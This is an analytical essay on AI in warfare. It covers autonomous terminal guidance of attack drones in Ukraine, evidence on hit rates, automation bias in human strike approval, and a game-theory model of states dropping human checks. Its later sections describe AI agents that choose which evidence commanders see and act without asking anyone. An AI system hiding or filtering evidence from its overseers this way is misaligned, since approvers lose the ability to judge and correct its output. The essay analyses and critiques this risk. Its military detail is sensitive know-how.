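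Navies and armies accepted automatic missile defences largely because they would otherwise be hit. It also helped that few other things approach a ship as fast as a missile, that civilians are seldom close by on the open sea, and that the crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on. Even so, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

An attack drone looking for lorries on a road has a harder task, because a military lorry can look exactly like a civilian one. The unit that launched the drone often has time to wait for a better view, but it may not have a working radio link to the drone.

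### Why pilots lose control near the target

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's commands.

A jammer has an advantage near the target because it is closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 250 metres from it, the noise arrives 400 times as strong as the commands.

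CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone that loses its pilot's commands 250 metres from the target and flies straight on at 20 metres per second needs 12.5 seconds to cover that distance. By then, a lorry moving at 10 metres per second will be 125 metres from where the pilot last aimed.

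Jamming, hills and buildings can all block the signal between a drone and its pilot, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones. Pilots told CSIS that the picture could lag by two to three seconds, in which time a moving lorry can travel 20 to 30 metres.

Armed forces also counter jamming in other ways. The Strategist, the website of an Australian defence think tank, reports that Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. It says Russia also uses nearby drones to relay signals to one another. Onboard software is attractive partly because it also helps with the delay, the hills and inexperienced pilots.

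Onboard guidance does much less against physical defences. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps put jamming at only about 10% of the overall effort to stop drones. Russian troops also hang nets over roads, fly interceptors and post men with shotguns. His estimate may not hold close to the front, but it suggests that jamming better explains why onboard guidance was developed than all that units now want from it.

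### From holding a target to searching alone

Terminal guidance is the software that steers a weapon over the last stretch of an attack. In a demonstration that CSIS describes, the pilot saw a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck through the video while another flew the drone towards it. Basic tracking software only has to find the part of each new frame that best matches what the pilot marked, so it can follow a truck without identifying it as one.

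People often call a drone "autonomous" whether it takes over only the last stretch of an attack or does much more. The important difference is what a person has chosen before the drone hits something.

| What the software does | What a person has chosen | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a chosen target | One particular vehicle | Many sources document it in Ukraine; Russia rates its own technology as fairly mature |
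| Finds the target again after losing it | One particular vehicle, but the software judges which one that is | Ukrainian experts describe it, without separate results |
| Chooses among targets of a set type | The type of target, and in most accounts the final target too | Ukrainian units use software that marks candidates; one officer says it can also choose |
| Searches an area alone | An area and a type of target | Ukrainian intelligence claims it for a Russian drone; accounts of Ukrainian drones conflict |

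Drones now routinely stay locked on a chosen target. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian troops lock drones onto a target and let them fly the last few hundred metres alone. According to the military news site Trench Art, small FPV drones began getting this software on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military rates its own computer vision between 6 and 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. That rating covers the whole field and does not show how many Russian drones carry such software.

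Software that finds a target again after losing it has to make a new judgement. Suppose a truck drives behind a barn and two similar trucks come out. The software has to decide which one the pilot chose, and if it picks the wrong one, the drone will hit a vehicle that nobody selected. *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes a specialist who says that software can reacquire a target and carry on after jamming has interrupted control. The article does not say how often the software reacquires the right one.

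### Who chooses the Hornet's targets

The best-documented case of software that picks out targets is the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone from the US company Perennial Autonomy. Ukrainian units use it against Russian supply lorries far behind the front. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026) relays an account by the German journalist Julian Röpcke, based on video from the Azov corps. The software marks possible targets in green, those designated earlier or selected by the operator in purple, and the one the operator has chosen to attack in red. The drone then flies into that target.

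The Azov officer told TWZ that units divide a road into sections and send drones there in "hunting mode". The software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, which lets a unit launch several drones at once, but his unit's policy is that only the operator decides to strike. A Janes weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) said Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a general area and have AI direct them onto targets as they find them. He did not say whether a person approves each target.

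A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 drones a day. The source did not say how many strikes went ahead without an operator's approval, and there may have been none.

Russian statements don't settle the question either. In July 2026 the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told the state broadcaster Vesti that the Hornet's makers had left both the choice of target and the attack to code (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he dismissed the drone's "smart AI" as preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). The two statements are compatible,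 because a preset algorithm can pick a target without a person. But Kuzyakin works for the other side in the war, and neither report includes evidence from a captured drone.

### The Russian drone that may search alone

Russia's V2U is the main candidate for a drone that searches for targets without a person. Ukraine's military intelligence claims that it can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, despite civilian casualties. It bases this on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us that found no equipment for operator control.

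If that is right, nobody could have steered those drones. But Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites the same intelligence service as saying that an operator can fly the V2U over a mobile-phone network. Russia may have built several versions, which would explain both findings. The evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

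A drone that can search for targets on its own may still struggle to recognise them. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies also move troops in civilian vehicles, which software would struggle to identify as military unless the footage showed soldiers getting in. Russian units have also painted zebra stripes on some lorries, apparently to confuse the software.

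### What terminal guidance does to the hit rate

The most quoted figures come from a March 2025 study by Bondar, who reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones for a hit, which is 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. The difference is greater for a unit that needs to be fairly sure of success. Two drones at 75% give a 94% chance of at least one hit, which would take 17 drones at 15%.

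These figures came from interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, which makes it less likely that one person made them up. But some of the companies sell guidance software, and the study includes no records of individual flights.

The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots typically hit 30 to 50% of the time. At 40%, a skilled pilot needs an average of 2.5 drones per hit, so guidance would roughly halve that number rather than cut it to a fifth. The study describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a starting rate of 20% but not 10 or 15%.

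It is unclear which flights the percentages include. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 40 to nets, gunfire and faults before anyone sees a target. If the software then guides 75% of the remaining 60 to a hit, the unit gets 45 hits, or one for every 2.2 drones launched. If the manual figure counts every launch but the guided figure counts only drones that locked on, the comparison makes the software look better than it is.

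A drone can "hit" its target without destroying it. CSIS notes that the software aims for a reasonable radius, so it will usually strike a tank but may miss the weak spot a good pilot would choose. The figures also don't show how many drones hit the wrong vehicle.

A more controlled test supports part of the claim. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes trials of seven companies' drones in September 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits in up to three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did.

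A drone with a true hit rate of 75% would pass such a test 84% of the time, so about six out of seven should pass. At 15%, it would pass only 6% of the time. But if all seven had a true rate of 60%, there would still be about a 23% chance that six or more would pass. The test therefore makes a very low hit rate implausible but does not confirm 75%. The ministry does not mention jamming, decoys or other vehicles, the conditions that matter most in combat.

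The ministry also says successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in 2026. It does not give the starting number, and the increase could come entirely from using more of these drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance, and that Bondar estimated the military wanted at least half to have it in 2025.

### Delta and the new work of the pilot

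Pilots get some of their targets from Ukraine's Delta system, which puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops on a shared digital map. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs its recognition software in Delta's Vezha module and says the software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Other software transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and adds what it finds to the map, so drone crews can fly to the place and check.

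Delta is also the main source of the 5 million labelled frames that the ministry lets developers use to train recognition software. Units can earn reward points for recorded strikes, and the footage they supply helps developers build software that takes over more of the units' work.

Flying an FPV drone by hand is hard because the pilot has to control its tilt, direction and power continuously. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. The pilot still brings the drone to the area, looks for the target and decides whether to attack, but no longer needs the skill to steer the drone into the target. A pilot with one day's training may be unable to take over when the tracking fails, so an army that relies on such pilots could find it hard to recover its manual flying skills.

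The change has gone further with interceptors, which are drones that destroy other drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system that automates 95% of the work from launch to destroying a Shahed, a long-range attack drone. The operator follows the targets on a screen, selects one and gives the order to attack. The system then flies to the target, identifies the Shahed and attacks it. The remaining 5% includes the decision to attack, but the ministry doesn't explain what the 95% measures.

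Interceptors have much in common with Phalanx. They have little time to act, the target carries nobody, and a missed Shahed may hit a city. The main dangers to people from an interception are falling wreckage and mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone. There is less reason to require a human decision at the last moment than when a drone dives at a lorry with a driver inside.

### Whether the pilot can still call off the attack

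Defenders of terminal guidance can point out that the pilot has already chosen the target. The software takes over the steering, and the drone then does roughly what guided anti-tank missiles have done for years. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either. Guidance may also protect bystanders, because a jammed drone without it can crash almost anywhere.

Unlike an artillery crew, a drone pilot can see through the camera that the lorry he is attacking is an ambulance, that a child has walked up to it or that its driver has raised his hands, and can steer away. Older drones usually missed when jamming cut the link to the pilot, but a drone with terminal guidance will probably hit, even if the pilot has changed his mind.

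This matters more the longer the drone flies alone. CSIS reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on at 300 metres flies for 15 seconds before it hits, compared with 50 seconds from 1 kilometre and 100 seconds from 2 kilometres. Software that locks on from farther away gives jammers less opportunity to stop an attack but leaves more time for a civilian to enter the area.

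Some systems keep the pilot involved for as long as the link works. One that CSIS describes lets the pilot make small corrections during the final approach, and Röpcke says the Hornet sends clear video over the Starlink satellite network until just before impact. The pilot might still call off such an attack, provided the designers included a command for it and the pilot is watching that drone rather than another. To judge how much automatic guidance reduces the chance of an attack being called off, one would need to know how often pilots flying by hand break off after choosing a target. The reduction is small if they almost never do.

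Someone also has to decide in advance what a drone does when the link fails. If it breaks off the attack, jammers work again and the unit loses much of the benefit it wanted from the software, so units have a strong reason to let the drone continue. If the operator has already chosen a vehicle, the drone carries out that decision, but if the link fails before the operator has approved any of the marked vehicles, the software chooses the target.

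The specialist in the UNN article also warns that a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself before searching for a target may make an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops. He would have an operator guide it to the target area first. The Azov officer's rule that the operator decides is stricter, but it is a policy rather than a limit of the drone, so a unit could abandon the rule without buying new equipment.

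## What the person who approves a strike can still judge

The US and Ukrainian militaries both say that a person makes the final decision to strike. This safeguard works only if that person can recognize a bad request and is free to refuse it.

### What a real check needs

An approver can glance at a picture in a few seconds but needs longer to question it. Extra time helps only if the approver also has evidence that the software did not use. Suppose ten of 100 strike requests are mistakes. If the approver sees only the images that the software analysed, a decoy that fooled the software will probably fool the approver too, who might catch two of the ten. If a radar return or a patrol's report lets the approver catch eight, the number of wrong targets approved falls from eight to two with the same software.

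The display can also hide evidence. Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers had to choose between marking a person with a box or a blob. A blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

The approver also has to know how the machine fails. Manson gave an example from Afghanistan in 2001, when the battery ran out in a device US troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. Someone who knew about the reset could have prevented this by rechecking the coordinates.

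Finally, the approver needs the authority to refuse without being punished for it. An officer who refuses to strike a real launcher, which then fires on friendly troops, will have to explain the decision. If nobody investigates the strikes that the same officer approves, approving is the safer choice for the officer's career, whatever the evidence shows. Officers therefore have to be held responsible for bad approvals as well as bad refusals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) lists similar conditions for meaningful control: a person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in and be held responsible.

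When these conditions are missing, people may fall into automation bias and follow a machine's advice when they could have known it was wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this erodes a user's ability to control an AI system. The error can be an act, such as approving a wrong target, or an omission, such as overlooking a hospital because the software gave no warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. An army that guards against only one of these errors may make the other more common.

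### The Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. Less than two weeks later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

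The friend-or-foe signal should have given the crews independent evidence, but it failed along with the tracking and left them little to check against. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that its training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The crew could have held fire, but if the missile on the screen had been real, waiting might have killed them. They therefore probably could not have known the machine was wrong, and the case shows the effect of lacking independent evidence, time and relevant training more clearly than it shows automation bias.

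In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of harmful distrust. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

According to the US Navy's inquiry, Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. By this account, they misread the system more than they distrusted it, so the case is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it first seems. The correct data was on their screens, and the captain had the authority to wait. But the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it shot down the airliner only about seven minutes after take-off.

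Teaching crews to trust their machines less might have saved the two jets, but it would not have saved the airliner in 1988, because the person who made the final decision acted against correct data.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice better than accidents can, because nobody investigates the occasions when things go well. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wing tips and tail.

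Participants began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and some features were hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

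People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

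The evidence for the 16% is thin because it comes from the far end of the fitted curve, where there were few participants. Three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran up to 0.86. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since the new answer may be right. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

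The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while guessing between the two answers would average 2.5. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice, but most soldiers who check targets should be better at their task. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the military because the task was simple and they had no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Their later study with Laura Resnick Samotin found that the groups did differ.

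### West Point cadets take the same test

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. The paper reports several rates that are easy to confuse:

| What the rate counts | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer, in all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
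| Average switching rate in the comparison of AI and human advice; the paper does not explain why it is lower than the first rate | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same mistake, as a share of only those rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

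The third and fourth rows describe the same behaviour, but one counts only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Those were about half of all rounds, so the rate in that row is roughly double. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The cadets had also done much better during practice, getting 77% right against the public's 52%, but the difference in following wrong advice remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background.

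Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to it than to automation bias. The cadets saw AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, so it was right in about 258 of them, and they kept their answer in 229. But the cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds, so in many of the 229 their first answer probably already matched the AI's and they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer, so the paper doesn't establish how often either group rejected good advice.

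The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), counting AI and human advice together. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Giving more weight to a well-tested aid is sensible in general, but in this experiment the aid described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who relies on such a label depends on whoever did the testing.

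### How far the results carry over to a headquarters

Cadets are not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They got a small amount of course credit for completing the survey and faced no penalty for wrong answers. Each round took seconds, which is closer to a rushed check than to an analyst's work on a planned target. Members of the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the task doesn't depend on technical knowledge, but some of the difference in attitudes to AI may come from those three years rather than from military training.

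Two features of the experiment's design probably made people more resistant to bad advice than they would be at work. They answered before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the software's yellow box first. In the easier rounds, they also had all the evidence they needed, which people checking real recommendations often lack. When the task became harder, participants in the nine-country survey changed their answers more often.

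"Black Box Warfare", a study of serving soldiers, came closer to real conditions. According to its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the study tested a purpose-built replica of an AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

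These results fit badly with the reports of 20-second checks in Gaza, but both may be true. In an experiment, each person decides alone and faces no demand for more targets, whereas a commander in war can order staff to accept the software's lists. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, and would blame acceptance under such orders on the organisation rather than the individual's psychology.

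Whether a refusal counts as aversion also depends on what the software assessed. If software correctly identifies a fighter and an officer refuses the strike because a family lives next door, the officer has not rejected correct advice, because the identification did not cover the risk to the family. If officers refuse more strikes as expected civilian deaths rise, they may partly be exercising the judgement that the law requires.

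An explanation that makes officers accept more recommendations is an improvement only if they accept more of the right ones without also accepting many more wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that designs that make people verify the output for themselves protect best against automation bias, while explanations that are simplistic or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

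Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys in which US military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on its proper use and oversight. The cadets had similar opinions. Most found AI exciting, but more disagreed than agreed that it was more accurate than people. These attitudes are less informative than behaviour, because someone who doubts that AI is more accurate than people can still approve whatever appears on the screen at the end of a long shift.

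### How a sceptic ends up clicking "accept"

The sceptical army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" is only one person, and his account doesn't show that any of the targets he accepted were wrong. If the software was nearly always right, he was right to accept nearly everything. But according to GZERO Media, he had little idea why the software recommended each target, so he had no good way to spot any mistakes.

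Even a careful targeter can become less sceptical over time. Suppose one nomination in 100 is wrong, and a new targeter checks the first 50 thoroughly. The chance of finding no mistakes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. After 50 checks that found nothing wrong, most people would start to check less. If the unit then accepts 5,000 nominations without checking, about 50 of them will be wrong.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore lead people to check less carefully, although there may still be fewer mistakes overall. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise describes how systems that reduce people's mental load also encourage them to hand over judgement they should keep.

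Manson told Hendrix that Maven's builders counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing the human at three of these points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision to strike, but the quality of that decision depended on the work at the earlier points, where fewer people were examining the evidence.

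### When agents choose the evidence

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that AI agents used for data fusion and battle management leave the person approving a strike with nothing substantial to judge. She doesn't object to every use of agents, and accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted this one. The Pentagon's Agent Network, whose agents are meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders, appears to come close to the use she describes.

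In one of her examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent could search all available sensors, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and name the most probable truck. Older software could look only for things its programmers had anticipated.

Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful. They act on their own initiative, for example by sending another drone when they need more data. They interpret reports that conflict or have no fixed format. They break a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorder them as the situation changes. They store earlier cases and use them to interpret new ones. An agent with a record of how tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour might accept a less certain identification the next time, without asking anyone.

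In Davidovic's view, each of these moves a decision away from people, because the agent now decides what to look for, how much evidence is enough, what the commander meant and when to ask a human. Opinions differ on how much human judgement a strike needs, so she proposes that, at a minimum, a person's judgement must form part of the explanation of why forces struck this target and not another. That explanation usually lies in the intelligence and how someone put it together. She concludes that if an agent did that work, the approver's signature explains very little about why forces chose the target.

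Davidovic considers the objection that developers exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that the agent keeps revising its plan in response to new events, so the developers' intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that only other software could keep up with the agent, so people would be judging whether that software worked, not whether the target was right.

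The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this to a case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She made the decision, but she got it wrong because the officer withheld evidence.

### Commanders have always relied on other people's reading

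The comparison with prosecutors is persuasive, but it involves only people. Prosecutors have always depended on what the police choose to tell them, and commanders on what their intelligence staff choose to report. A general in 1944 did not examine the aerial photographs himself. If relying on someone else's selection removes judgement from a decision, most military decisions lacked judgement long before software was involved. The argument therefore holds only if relying on an AI agent differs in some relevant way from relying on a human subordinate.

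A commander can question an analyst, or the officers who draft a plan, and may know from experience that the analyst exaggerates. The analyst has a duty under the law of war and can face punishment for hiding evidence. An AI agent can answer questions too, but its explanation is also generated text and may not describe how it reached its result.

Some of these differences depend on how armed forces build and use the software. Manson told Hendrix that people had suggested to her that such systems could improve accountability, because they tag every piece of data and let investigators trace it afterwards. A human staff rarely leaves such a complete record. If the approver can open the original reports, see what the agent discarded and consult an analyst who has read the reports independently, approval means as much as it did with a human staff. Davidovic's conclusion holds if an agent produces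 hundreds of recommendations a day and nobody reads the underlying reports. Her argument therefore seems to show that approval can become empty under conditions that speed makes likely, but not that it must.

Even in the worst case, a commander can still judge whether this kind of target is worth attacking today, whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable and whether it would be better to wait. These are important decisions that no agent has to make, but the commander bases them on facts the agent supplies. If the agent reports that a building is empty when a family is inside, even a careful commander will judge the strike as an attack on an empty building.

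Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating human approval as their main safeguard wherever it has no real effect, because this distracts from better safeguards. She includes among these new testing methods and parts of the controlling software that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule could send every report of civilians near a target to a person, however the agent assesses the report.

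Armed forces could also measure whether an approval still has any effect. During an exercise, they could mix 20 false nominations with 80 correct ones and give the approvers the usual time and screens. An approver who accepts all 100 adds nothing to the software, while one who refuses 18 of the false nominations and only two of the correct ones adds a great deal. The test needs correct nominations because otherwise an approver could pass by refusing everything. For real operations, Manson says outsiders would need to know how long the military takes over each decision and how many separate sources it uses to confirm each target.

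## Why rivalry between states favours handing over more tasks

Every check on a strike takes time, and in war the enemy can use that time. Even a government that values human approval may therefore drop the requirement if it expects its rival to do so.

### How one minute can decide an exchange of fire

Suppose two artillery batteries detect each other at the same moment. Each needs three minutes to prepare a shot and one more for an officer to approve it, and a shell takes 30 seconds to arrive. If both wait for approval, both fire after four minutes. If one skips it, its shells land after three and a half minutes, and the other battery may never fire. If the shells take 90 seconds to arrive, the slower battery will have fired before they land, so skipping approval gains much less.

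The pressure to drop human approval grows as software speeds up the other steps. If a targeting chain takes 20 minutes, including 2 for approval, dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If software cuts the other 18 minutes to 1, dropping it saves two-thirds.

Armed forces were shortening the kill chain long before AI. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, write that turning aerial photographs into a finished target file could take weeks or months in the Second World War. In 1991, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and could be miles away by the time US radar had located them. Armed drones later let the crew watching a target also fire at it. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Cooper said AI helped US leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

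### A game with two states and one check

Suppose each of two states either keeps a human check on its strikes or drops it. If only one drops it, that state gains *g* from being faster, and the other loses *l* from being slower. A state without the check also loses *e* on average from machine errors that a person would have caught. If both drop it, neither is faster and each loses *e*. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

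| | Second state keeps the check | Second state drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps the check | 0, 0 | −*l*, *g* − *e* |
| First state drops it | *g* − *e*, −*l* | −*e*, −*e* |

Suppose *g* is 4 and *l* is 6, so that being hit first hurts more than hitting first helps. Suppose also that errors do little harm, with *e* = 2. If the rival keeps the check, a state gets 2 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. If the rival drops the check, the state gets −2 by dropping its own and −6 by keeping it. Dropping the check is better whatever the rival does, so both states drop it and get −2, although both would have got 0 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

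If *e* = 5 and its rival keeps the check, a state gets −1 by dropping its own check and 0 by keeping it. If the rival drops the check, the state gets −5 by dropping its own and −6 by keeping it. Both states would now keep the check if each trusted the other to do the same. If a state thinks its rival will drop the check with probability *p*, keeping its own gives −6*p* on average and dropping it gives −1 − 4*p*, so dropping is better once *p* exceeds 50%. At *e* = 4.2, dropping is better once *p* exceeds 10%. If *e* = 8, a state should keep the check even if its rival doesn't.

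The result therefore depends on how much speed wins, how much harm the errors do, and whether a rival can see the check. When *e* = 5, proof that the other side keeps its check would be enough for each state to keep its own. When *e* = 2, proof helps only if the states face each other repeatedly. A state that drops its check gains 2 in the first crisis, but if the rival notices and does the same, both lose 2 in every later one. If the rival needs ten crises to notice, the state that dropped its check first benefits for a long time.

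Other states can't easily see whether a human check is in place. Satellites can show how many launchers a state has, but not whether an officer reads a request before approving it. A state could also remove the check overnight by changing a software setting. Proving that the check exists may help an enemy by revealing how many seconds it takes.

Real governments don't know these numbers, and their checks can also thin out without any decision by the government.

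### What governments and military writers say about speed

The US government made the argument openly in a strategy memo that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend. In the game's terms, this is a claim that *e* is smaller than *l*, but the memo gives no estimate of either.

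Hegseth mainly wants the department to adopt AI faster. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and his list of "blockers" to eliminate includes obstacles in testing and certification. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. The department wants AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but Hegseth does not tell commanders to stop approving strikes. The checks most directly at risk are those done before software reaches a headquarters. Weakening them could make the software's errors more frequent and the commander's approval more important.

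Chinese military writers discuss "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes central to both weapons and command. China has no official definition of the term, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Of these, 132 mentioned military AI. Forty dealt with its use in decision-making and 27 with unmanned weapons, and many expected AI to make commanders faster.

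Later Chinese statements are similar. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian wants AI to automate decisions in real time. After the strikes on Iran, PLA Daily called a rapid shift to AI in combat "inevitable" (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology all but forces armies to change how they fight, often against their commanders' will.

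Rong and Hu (2025), two scholars at China's National Defense University, argue in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* that AI that matched human intelligence would favour the attacker so much that the best defence would be to strike first. They ask whether such a system should have the authority to fire. They write that it would deter enemies much less without that authority, but that granting it would let machines decide who lives. They are writing about future AI, and conclude that it must remain under human control.

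The best evidence on Russia is *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a study of Russian and Chinese military writing up to October 2024. Russian authors acknowledge the danger of an arms race but consider military AI essential because they believe falling behind would threaten the country's sovereignty. In 2020 President Putin called AI a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. Ukraine's defence ministry also cites speed as a reason to use AI, but for the steps before a person decides to strike.

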